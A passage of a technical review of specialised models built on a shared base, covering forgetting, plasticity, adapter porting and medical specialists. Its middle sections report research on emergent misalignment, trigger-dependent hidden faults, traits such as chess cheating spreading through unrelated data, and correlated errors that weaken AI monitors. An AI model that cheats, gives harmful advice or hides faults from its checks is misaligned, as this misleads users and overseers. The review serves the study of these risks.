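Results for robots are more favourable. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained large pretrained robot models on simulated tasks one after another, using LoRA and reinforcement learning with no special protection against forgetting. Average forgetting on three sets of tasks was 0.3, 1.0 and −2.4 percentage points, where a negative number means that performance on old tasks improved. With elastic weight consolidation, the models forgot about as little but learned less well, succeeding 66.1 per cent of the time on one set, compared with 81.2 per cent without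 it. All the tasks used the same kinds of camera image and arm movement, which probably made them much more compatible than medical questions and navigation.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which many domains lack. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model on-policy from worked examples instead. They use on-policy distillation, with the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher copy sees the question and an expert's answer, while the student sees only the question. With an example in view, a 7-billion-weight model chose the right tool call every time, compared with 42 per cent of the time without one. Its outputs still stayed much closer to the original model's than those of a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning.

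When that model learned chemistry, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence, self-distillation largely kept the earlier skills, while ordinary fine-tuning lost each skill as training on the next began. Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long. It depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in the prompt. A 3-billion-weight model did worse with self-distillation than with fine-tuning, while a 14-billion-weight model did seven points better.

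### A hundred tasks in a row

Most of these experiments stop after a handful of tasks, but a common base might serve a hundred specialists. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another, without access to examples from earlier sets. Each set had 50 or 100 pairs, drawn from random symbols, invented facts or real trivia. After the last set, they tested the model on the same questions used in training.

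After ordinary sequential training, the model retained 1.2 per cent of the answers. A model that remembered all of the last set and nothing else would score 1 per cent. With the best single remedy, the model retained 8.1 per cent.

Combining four remedies raised the result to 34.9 per cent. The researchers had the model replay questions and answers it had generated, kept its predictions on new material close to those of its previous version, protected important weights, and merged each finished adapter into the model's weights before starting a new one for the next set. Replay and merging helped most, and their joint effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects.

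Two-thirds of the answers were still gone. Unrelated facts are an especially hard test because learning one doesn't help with remembering another. Skills that overlap should last longer. But for a growing list of drug codes or court deadlines, the result favours a shared store, where adding an entry doesn't overwrite the others, although entries can go out of date.

### When a network stops learning well

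A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network to tell apart thousands of pairs of image categories, one pair after another, such as cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. Each pair was about as hard as the last, and the researchers tested only the current one, so forgetting could not affect the result. On early pairs the network got up to 88 per cent of test images right. By the 2,000th it did little better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers, and with some settings it did worse.

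In a second experiment, a network learned 100 image categories, five at a time, and kept training on the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same categories. By the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower, so its earlier learning was now hurting its performance.

Many of the networks' units had become almost inactive and others duplicated one another, leaving fewer distinct features to build on. The weights had also often grown large, which makes them harder to change. A penalty on large weights helped, but continual backpropagation worked best. This method keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values, and with it the networks went on learning for as long as the experiments ran.

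Researchers have now seen the effect in language models, but mainly in small ones. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens at each turn. From time to time they trained a copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded it. Every model learned Vietnamese more slowly after enough rotations. The larger models learned it faster at first, because practice on other languages helped, but later slowed down. Three small models trained on all eight languages mixed together also declined, so abrupt switches between languages are not the only cause.

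The number of turns before the decline began was roughly

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · *P*^0.83

where *P* is the number of weights, leaving out those that represent individual tokens. Doubling the size of the model therefore postpones the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the fitted curve puts the start at about 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion, at about 9 trillion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that this agrees with earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. They found no consistent sign of this at 7 billion weights.

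The curve extends far beyond the models it was fitted to, and the measured slowdowns were small. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) also reports only a mild effect when a half-billion-weight Qwen model learned three tasks in turn. If the 9-trillion figure is about right, a 7-billion-weight model already trained on a trillion tokens could be trained on another 160 specialisms of 50 billion tokens each before the decline began. Forgetting is a much more immediate problem for most developers.

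Remedies for the two problems can conflict. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) finds that a stronger penalty on large weights during pretraining can make a model easier to fine-tune, but that the more adaptable models sometimes lose more of their earlier knowledge.

### Replacing the common model

The common model eventually becomes outdated. Its successor may have a different structure, and then the old adapters and task vectors don't fit it. *Heirloom* (2026), on carrying a phone user's personal settings from one model to the next, gives the example of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3.5-2B. The older model has 28 layers of ordinary attention. The newer one has 24 layers, and 18 of them use another kind of attention with different matrices. The newer model also divides text into tokens differently, with a vocabulary of about 248,000 instead of 152,000.

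If the new version is the old model after further training, the adapter still fits but may not work. Further training can rearrange the features in earlier layers, so a combination that used to indicate a drug interaction may now indicate something else. *ReLoRA* (2026) tested old adapters on updated versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that their performance depended on the kind of update. Retraining every adapter restored performance reliably but delayed the release of every service that used one.

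Several methods try to port an adapter with less work, and they differ mainly in what the developer must have kept. Trans-LoRA, as *GRAFT* (2026) describes it, generates artificial examples of the task, filters them, and uses them to train a new adapter to imitate the old one. *Heirloom* also has the new model learn from the old personalised one, so the phone doesn't have to store labelled examples. *GRAFT* starts from the old adapter and continues with ordinary training on the new model, which requires task data.

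*Cross-LoRA* (2025) uses neither data nor training. It finds the main directions in the weight matrices of both models, matches them, and rewrites the adapter in terms of the new model's directions. *LoRA-X* (2025) restricts an adapter from the start to directions that its base model already uses, so that it can later be projected onto a related model. In tests with image generators, a restricted adapter carried a "BlueFire" visual style to a new model, while an ordinary adapter moved the same way did not. But a developer can't apply the restriction to an existing adapter without retraining it on its original data, and *GRAFT* notes that some of that data was never released.

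How much of a specialist's gain survives depends on the method, the two models and the task, so a figure from one case is a poor guide to another. Recovery is a useful measure here too, if it compares the result with a specialist retrained from the new common model. Comparing only with the old specialist can mislead. If that specialist scored 70 on a medical test and the new common model scores 72, reproducing the specialist perfectly would lower the new model's score.

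A picture in the right style is also weak evidence that a medical specialist would keep its accuracy. Retraining is safer for a developer who has kept the training examples and tests, since the most expensive part of the work is already done.

### Do specialists need a common origin?

Porting would be easier if all good models learned much the same features. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that they do, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it, images, text and sounds are all partial views of one underlying reality. As models improve, their representations should therefore converge on the statistical structure of that reality, even if the models differ in design and one learns from pictures and another from words.

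Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether different models place the same items close together. Suppose a vision model represents 1,000 pictures and a language model represents their captions. For each item, a researcher lists the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. Unrelated models would share about 1 per cent of these neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues found more overlap between more capable models.

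Models that agree in this way don't necessarily have interchangeable parts. If one model represents every item as (*x*, *y*) and another as (*y*, −*x*), the distances between items are identical, so each item has the same neighbours in both. But an adapter built to respond to *x*, the first coordinate in the first model, would respond to *y* in the second. Someone would first have to work out the translation between the two models, for instance from items that both have represented.

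Later tests support only part of the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues estimated how much similarity would appear by chance if the items in the two models were paired at random. Larger models can score higher through chance similarity alone. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after correcting for chance, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for measures that compare whole representations but remained for measures based on neighbours. Larger models increasingly agreed on which items were close to one another, but not on how close they were.

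*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with the neighbour measure, and that researchers don't agree on what the models would be converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that correlations between two models can't establish that their features stand for the same things in the world, and that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious.

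Shared neighbours give some reason to expect that features can be translated between separately trained models, but an adapter also depends on the features' exact directions and sizes. Specialists built on different bases can exchange text or read the same store, but they can't yet share an adapter directly.

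## Faults that spread through a common base

Specialists made from one model can inherit its faults as well as its skills. A fault that appears in one specialist can also reach the others when a developer combines them or trains one on another's answers. Researchers usually study this by planting a fault and then checking whether it appears where they didn't plant it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

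Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025, and *Nature* published it the following year. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or unethical, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers praised Nazis and others gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

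Another language model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes thresholds under which an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

Training on secure code did not have this effect. In the original tests, training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes did not have it either. The second control is more informative because the code still had security flaws and only the stated reason for writing it had changed.

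The effect also occurs with training data other than code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports it in GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong answers in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same kinds of question did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to find in a large dataset.

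A legal specialist trained on bad legal advice may therefore also give harmful medical advice, which a test confined to law would miss. Ordinary data seem less dangerous than these constructed datasets. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the training had made the model slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

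The effect has appeared in several model families, including two large Qwen models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), but its size is hard to determine. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the measured rate depends on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. Across eight models and 13 datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

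### Villains or nearby examples

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o's internal features before and after the bad training. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned version they examined. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed such answers.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features raised misalignment to as much as 62 per cent. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, the common model has already learned to imitate villains from its general training data, and training it further on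 a few thousand bad answers makes that imitation more likely.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the whole model takes on an evil character. For 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far each test prompt lay from the bad training data in the base model's representation, before any training on that data. After the training, prompts closer to the data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They grouped the prompts before comparing them, so individual answers are probably less predictable than this figure suggests.

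The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. They also found no single internal direction for misalignment. In one model, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions were nearly perpendicular. Removing the insecure-code direction from the version trained on bad medical advice made its behaviour worse.

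The two explanations are partly compatible, since a villain feature could drive the harmful answers while distance determines which prompts activate it. The distance result is more useful for understanding specialised systems, because it implies that a fault spreads much as a skill does, to whatever the base represents as similar. It also implies that the worst behaviour will come on requests that resemble the bad data, which are the requests a router would send to that specialist.

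### Remedies that hide the fault

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only 200 harmless examples, after which it no longer showed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code when tested with general questions. Later work found that the fault can survive in situations that such questions don't cover.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) first tried diluting the bad data. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary conversation. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data, the figure rose to 22.3 per cent. In another mixture, a fifth of the examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. That model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on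 a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on harmless conversation after the insecure code had the same weakness. Even with 10,000 examples, some misalignment returned when the prompt contained coding cues. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control data from 2025 also misbehaved when a test prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a third remedy, which is to add an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits the bad behaviour. The aim is for the model to show the behaviour only when that instruction is present. Dubiński and colleagues found that this worked on ordinary prompts, but that the instruction itself and harmless instructions of a similar form then triggered misalignment. The problem was smaller when the model trained on its own answers or on answers that included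 reasoning.

It is also unclear how quickly models recover. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the answers were the same length, models could cycle repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. A developer who repairs a legal specialist should therefore test it on legal documents in their usual format as well as on general questions.

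### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can also pick up a fault from data that contain no bad examples. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they told a teacher model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. Software discarded any reply that contained more than numbers. They then trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. After training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more often.

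The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and a preference for wolves. With Qwen's default system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to as much as 50.4 per cent. When the prompt called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the share reached 97.9 per cent.

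Preferences are easy to produce with a short instruction, so Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested harder cases. They trained a teacher to count letters in text and had it answer 11,000 general requests unrelated to counting or spelling. Training on these answers raised a student's letter-counting score from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, while the teacher scored 95.2 per cent. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number lists answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with a woman's name and never for prompts with a man's name.

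In the most worrying case, the researchers altered a teacher so that it cheated in a computer chess game that could be won only by cheating. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Students trained on lists from unaltered or randomly altered teachers did not cheat more than the original.

### Why one small step is enough

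Cloud and colleagues proved that a little of this transfer has to happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument. Let *Δ* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* be a table of how strongly each unrelated output responds to each weight. The teacher's unrelated outputs have then shifted by about *JΔ*. One training step that pulls the student's outputs towards the teacher's changes the student's weights by

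*η* *J*ᵀ*JΔ*

where *η* is the size of the step. To find out whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, take the product of this change with *Δ*:

*Δ* · (*η* *J*ᵀ*JΔ*) = *η* |*JΔ*|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves at least partly in the same direction as the teacher did, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the unrelated outputs. If the teacher acquired its trait in a single training step, the student's step also reduces the error on the teacher's task, which the student was never trained on.

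Suppose a teacher and a student start as copies of a model with two weights, both 0, and learning a trait moves the teacher's weights to (0.2, 0.1). An unrelated output is the sum of the two weights, so the teacher gives 0.3 and the student gives 0. One training step towards the teacher's output, with *η* = 0.5, moves the student's weights to (0.15, 0.15), closer to the teacher's. If the student were made from a different model, the same output would depend on its weights in a different way. The dot product of the two models' weight changes would then no longer be a positive multiple of a square, and it could be negative.

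The proof covers one training step, but real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) followed training from start to finish in a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student then read an average of 55 per cent of digits correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

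At each step, the student's gradient was nearly at right angles to the gradient for reading digits, with an average cosine of only 0.0075. But the two were slightly aligned in 78 per cent of steps, which was enough for the student to learn to read digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part the two gradients shared at every step, accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent, though the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before.

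In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) show that the number of unrelated outputs limits how much can pass through them. The kind of output also matters. Zhang and Chen trained small networks to recognise both digits and clothes, then trained the teacher network to confuse trousers with sandals. They trained the student network to match only the teacher's answers about digits. A narrow network passed on about 41 per cent of the confusion, wider ones passed on less, and two small image-recognition networks with a more specialised design passed on almost none. A fault in one task therefore doesn't always pass to the student through the outputs for another.

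### When the transfer fails

A different base usually stops the transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, a student made from Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5 per cent at counting letters after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, about the same as a control's 9.3 per cent. Direct training on the task raised Nemotron's score to 80.9 per cent, so the task was not too hard for it.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains this through steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's internal features to shift its behaviour. An instruction to love cats acts much like such a vector. It also changes which numbers the model writes, in a way that differs from model to model, and a student that learns to reproduce these changes acquires nearly the same vector. Blank and colleagues found that traits without a strong vector did not transfer.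 But the vector is only part of the explanation, because the letter-counting student did better than the best single vector that Dubiński and colleagues could find.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depended on the rank of the adapter and disappeared when training could change all the weights. It largely disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. Removing Qwen's default prompt, for example, cut the rate for wolves from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent. Earlier studies also found that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, according to Hadley and Gultepe's *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).

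These failures give only limited reassurance. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe used other settings and three times as many examples, and their students, based on the same model, named the target animal almost every time. The effect also appeared in the small digit network, which had no adapters, so it can't be only a by-product of LoRA.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) showed that the trait can be present in the data even when a student doesn't pick it up. Their method searches for the instruction that would have made the original model most likely to write the data. In 18 of 20 runs on number lists, it found an instruction that named the right animal. Some Llama students that had learned almost nothing from such lists acquired the preference after a small change to their training.

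Hu and colleagues also describe a way for traits to pass between unrelated models. They used a small model to select 25,000 pairs of answers from an ordinary training set, choosing those that best matched an instruction to flatter the user or to be malicious. Training on these pairs strengthened the chosen trait in four other models.

### What this means for specialists that teach each other

Developers often have one specialist write training data for another. If both come from the same model, removing the bad answers is not enough to make the data safe. A medical specialist that has learned to cheat on its tests might pass on that tendency through good summaries of patient notes.

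Consolidation by distillation closely resembles these experiments. The teachers and the student share a starting checkpoint, and the student learns from the teachers' full probabilities, which usually carried the trait more strongly than sampled words did. In the French test, students that saw only the sampled numbers needed 50 times as many examples and still responded less often. The effect may be weaker in consolidation because developers often train all the weights and the student writes its own training text. None of the experiments tested on-policy distillation from several specialists, so the size of the risk is unknown.

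Using a teacher with a different base would block most of this transfer, but models need a shared base to be merged. A developer can instead have an unrelated model paraphrase the data, or search the data for hidden instructions as Hu and colleagues did. Their method has so far been tested only on datasets built to contain a trait. The risk should be lower when specialists read from a shared store without training on it, because the known mechanism works through changes to weights. The store can still pass on errors that are visible in its text.

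### When specialists make the same mistakes

Shared faults matter most when one system is supposed to catch another's errors. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of the dosing errors in a set of prescriptions. If their misses are independent, both will miss a given error 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same errors, both will miss it 10 per cent of the time, and the second checker will catch nothing that the first missed.

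Most real pairs fall between these extremes. If each checker misses a share *p* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, the chance that both checkers miss an error is 5.5 per cent. The second checker still catches almost half of what the first one misses, but the remaining risk is more than five times the 1 per cent that a developer would expect if they assumed independence.

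Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would agree 33 per cent of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, but large, accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

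Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), where models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. A specialised medical model may therefore get too favourable a review from a checker built on the same base.

The 33 models in the routing benchmark also seem to share faults. All of them got roughly 8 per cent of the questions wrong, since even choosing the best model for each question with hindsight scored only 91.6. If each model missed half the questions independently, all 33 would miss the same one about once in nine billion questions. Some of the questions they all missed are very hard, and some may have wrong answer keys, so shared training explains only part of the overlap.

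These comparisons mostly involve complete models from different developers. Specialists fine-tuned from one base have more in common, so their errors probably overlap more, although training on different domains may reduce the overlap. A developer can measure the overlap by giving two specialists the same 1,000 cases. If each gets 100 wrong, and 55 of those are the same cases, the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

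Tomašev and colleagues plan to make networks of agents safe by combining market rules, safeguards on each agent, monitoring and regulation. They consider these layers robust enough if their failures are largely uncorrelated. They also suggest that agents copied from one model may have fewer conflicts with one another. But agents that cooperate easily may also overlook the same danger.

### Repairing the base and confining the damage

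A common base also lets developers repair a fault once. If a hundred adapters use the same frozen model, correcting that model changes all hundred specialists, whereas separate full copies would each need their own repair. The developer still has to test every specialist again, because an old adapter may not work properly on the changed weights. An update that introduces a fault would also reach all hundred at once.

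A common base may make some faults easier to detect. Wang and colleagues could tell misaligned versions of GPT-4o from aligned ones by the activity of the toxic persona feature, sometimes before a problem appeared in the model's answers. One monitor might therefore cover many specialists made from the same model. However, Li, Dai and colleagues found that the directions they measured differed between advice and code, so a monitor built from one kind of fault could miss another.

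The case for separate specialists is that developers can test each one thoroughly and remove it if it fails. Belova and colleagues argue that small modular models are easier to validate, but they support this with reasoning, not experiments. There is some evidence that modules can confine changes, since removing FlexOlmo's news expert or replacing Morrison and colleagues' code expert hardly affected unrelated tasks. But those tests measured skill, and nobody had planted a harmful tendency in the experts.

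Whether a fault stays within one specialist also depends on the router. A legal specialist with a hidden fault can do little harm in medicine if it never receives medical questions, but this protection ends when a developer merges that specialist with the others. Testing each specialist separately also doesn't show how the whole system will behave. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may collude or fail to coordinate in ways that tests of each agent would not predict, and that it can be hard to tell which agent was responsible.

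## Do specialists outperform one general model?

A collection of specialists needs more testing and upkeep than one general model, so it is worth using only if it does the work better, or as well for less money. Arguments over whether specialists meet this standard often confuse quite different systems. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a specialist that Google DeepMind trained from scratch, whereas a medical model fine-tuned from a language model gets most of its ability from the common base. A general model may answer using only its own weights, or it may also use search engines, calculators and even specialist models as tools.

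### What the "no free lunch" theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues start from a fixed energy budget. A developer can spend it on a few tasks or spread it over many, and as the number of tasks grows without limit, the share for each approaches zero. When tasks compete for the same weights, learning one can also worsen performance on another. The "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seems to give this argument a mathematical basis.

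The theorem concerns search over a finite set of options, each with a score. For any two search methods *a* and *b* that never try the same option twice,

Σ_f P(*s* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ_f P(*s* | *f*, *m*, *b*)

Here *f* is one way of assigning scores to the options, and the sum covers every such assignment. P is the probability that a method's first *m* tries produce a particular series of scores, *s*. If every assignment is equally likely, no method finds good options faster than random guessing.

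A similar result holds for learning. Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, so there are 16 possible rules for assigning a yes or no to each combination. If a learner has seen the right answers for three combinations, two rules still fit, and they disagree about the fourth. Averaged over all 16 rules, every learner gets the unseen combination right half the time.

The theorem is hard to apply to real work because its average gives every rule equal weight, and with many inputs nearly all rules are patternless tables that nobody will ever need to learn. Diagnosis and contract law both involve language, time and cause, so one method can beat another at both and do worse only on patternless rules. Goldfeder and colleagues first use the theorem to object to any definition of AGI that covers everything computable, which is fair. But it has little bearing on whether to train one model or two,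 because developers usually train specialists and general models with the same algorithm.

The argument from resources is stronger, but it depends on how much the tasks overlap. Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, conjecture that reliability multiplied by the number of domains covered can't exceed a limit set by the budget. Doubling the coverage on a fixed budget would then halve the highest possible reliability. They offer no proof, but the *ATLAS* experiments with languages suggest that broader coverage does require more computation. If training computation is proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text, covering twice as many languages without loss of performance takes about 1.96 times as much computation. Training one model on all the languages therefore takes about as much computation as training two models on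 half of them each.

Goldfeder and colleagues also count a general model with internal experts as specialised. This makes their claim hard to refute, because any general model that wins might have specialised internally. Their prediction that a system concentrating on proteins will do better at them than a general one is easier to test. They still expect developers to need less knowledge of proteins over time, because they accept Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods which make use of more computing power tend to beat methods built on domain knowledge.

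### Medical models tested on their own graph

In *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025) made a medical specialist, QwQ-Med-3, from Alibaba's general reasoning model QwQ-32B. They used a graph of diseases, drugs and symptoms based on the Unified Medical Language System, which medical experts curate. Software followed paths of one to three links through the graph, such as from diabetes to kidney disease to anaemia, and a language model turned each path into a multiple-choice case. Gemini 2.5 Pro then used the path to write out the reasoning for each case. Training a low-rank adapter on 24,000 of these cases took about 20 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors.

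The team tested QwQ-Med-3 on ICD-Bench, a set of 3,675 questions spread evenly over 15 areas of medicine. It beat OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area.

The test favoured the specialist because the questions came from the same graph and question-writing procedure as its training cases. Dedhia and colleagues removed training cases whose whole path matched a test path, but deliberately allowed single links to appear in both. QwQ-Med-3 also answered each question up to 16 times and submitted the most common answer, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered once. The specialist's gain over QwQ was especially large on the hardest questions, partly because the paper defines difficulty by how often QwQ itself got a question wrong.

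Four medical tests from outside the graph give a fairer comparison between the specialist and the model it came from.

| Test | QwQ, one answer | QwQ-Med-3, one answer | QwQ, vote | QwQ-Med-3, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 85.6 | 82.7 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| PubMedQA | 71.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 78.2 |
| MedMCQA | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.6 | 73.3 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 90.5 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 92.9 |
| Average | 79.1 | 80.1 | 82.1 | 82.4 |

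Specialising raised QwQ's average score by 1.0 point for single answers and 0.4 points when answers were chosen by vote, but it lowered the score on MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams. Voting among the original QwQ's answers raised its average by 3.0 points. The original's single answers also scored higher on three of the four tests than those of Meerkat, a medical model that has more than twice as many weights and was trained on 441,000 examples. A good general base can evidently matter more than extensive medical training on a weaker one.

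Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, made a smaller specialist from Qwen3 14B. They fine-tuned it on 19,660 cases from the graph, then used reinforcement learning on another 5,000. A right answer earned 0.1 and a wrong one cost 1. The model could earn up to 1.5 more for using the terms on the graph's path in its reasoning, according to the formula

1.2 × (share of the path's terms used) + 0.3 if it used at least two

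Suppose a path has four terms. Leaving aside a penalty for repetition, a right answer whose reasoning uses three of them earns 1.3, and a wrong answer with the same reasoning earns 0.2. A right answer whose reasoning uses none of them earns 0.1. The reward therefore strongly favours reasoning that follows the graph's path, even over a correct answer reached another way.

The final specialist model answered 83.6 per cent of ICD-Bench questions correctly, compared with 76.0 per cent for a version that had only supervised fine-tuning. On the hardest questions, the original Qwen3 scored 19.9 per cent, below chance, and the specialist scored 56.8 per cent. Kansal and Jha report that the specialist also beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on questions built from four or five links, which are longer paths than any in its training.

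Memorised paths don't explain the result, because only 1 per cent of the test questions shared a chain of three links with a training case, and the model got 82.0 per cent right on questions that shared no links. But the model had practised on thousands of questions in the same style, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had not. Those two also weren't allowed to search the graph, though a hospital could let them do so. They were the leading general models of late 2025, and OpenAI has since moved on to the GPT-6 family.

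The specialist also did best, at 89.3 per cent, on the longest paths, which is odd because its accuracy should have fallen if five links were harder to follow than two. A model can probably answer some of these questions without following the path. One published question is about what matters most in choosing a treatment to help a 17-year-old cancer patient rebuild muscle. The specialist picks the right option, the danger of anabolic steroids in pregnancy, so a multiple-choice test marks it correct even though its reasoning includes the claim that a 17-year-old is "not yet of childbearing age".

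The graph may contribute less than the paper's title suggests. In trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning alone scored 70.9 per cent. Adding reinforcement learning with plain right-or-wrong rewards raised the score to 79.5 per cent, and combining the graph's reward with a heavier penalty for wrong answers raised it to 82.2 per cent.

### Specialists trained from scratch

Mini-Enedina is a model that only analyses how rotating shafts bend, how much stress they bear and when they might fail from fatigue. It has 37.5 million weights, about 1/850 as many as QwQ-Med-3. Leitão Filho and colleagues trained it from scratch on 60,000 problems in Portuguese, each with a worked solution from a conventional numerical solver.

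Every output on 6,000 new problems from the same generator had the right structure and passed an automatic check of its numbers. The model's perplexity was 1.08, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 93 per cent. This figure overstates the model's ability, because much of each answer is standard program code, which is easy to predict. On the fatigue problems, 15 per cent of the outputs did not end correctly.

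Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge that no engineer assessed the answers and that real requests may differ from their templates. They also did not fine-tune a general model on the same problems, so the experiment can't show that training from scratch was better. Another obvious comparison is with a general model that reads the engineer's request and runs the original solver. That system would probably be at least as accurate as Mini-Enedina, which learned to imitate the solver's answers.

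When asked about history or literature, Mini-Enedina repeats itself and produces nonsense. Its developers consider this safer than a plausible mistake, because the user notices at once. That is reasonable for questions far outside the domain, but if asked about a slightly different kind of beam, the model might give a wrong answer that looks normal.

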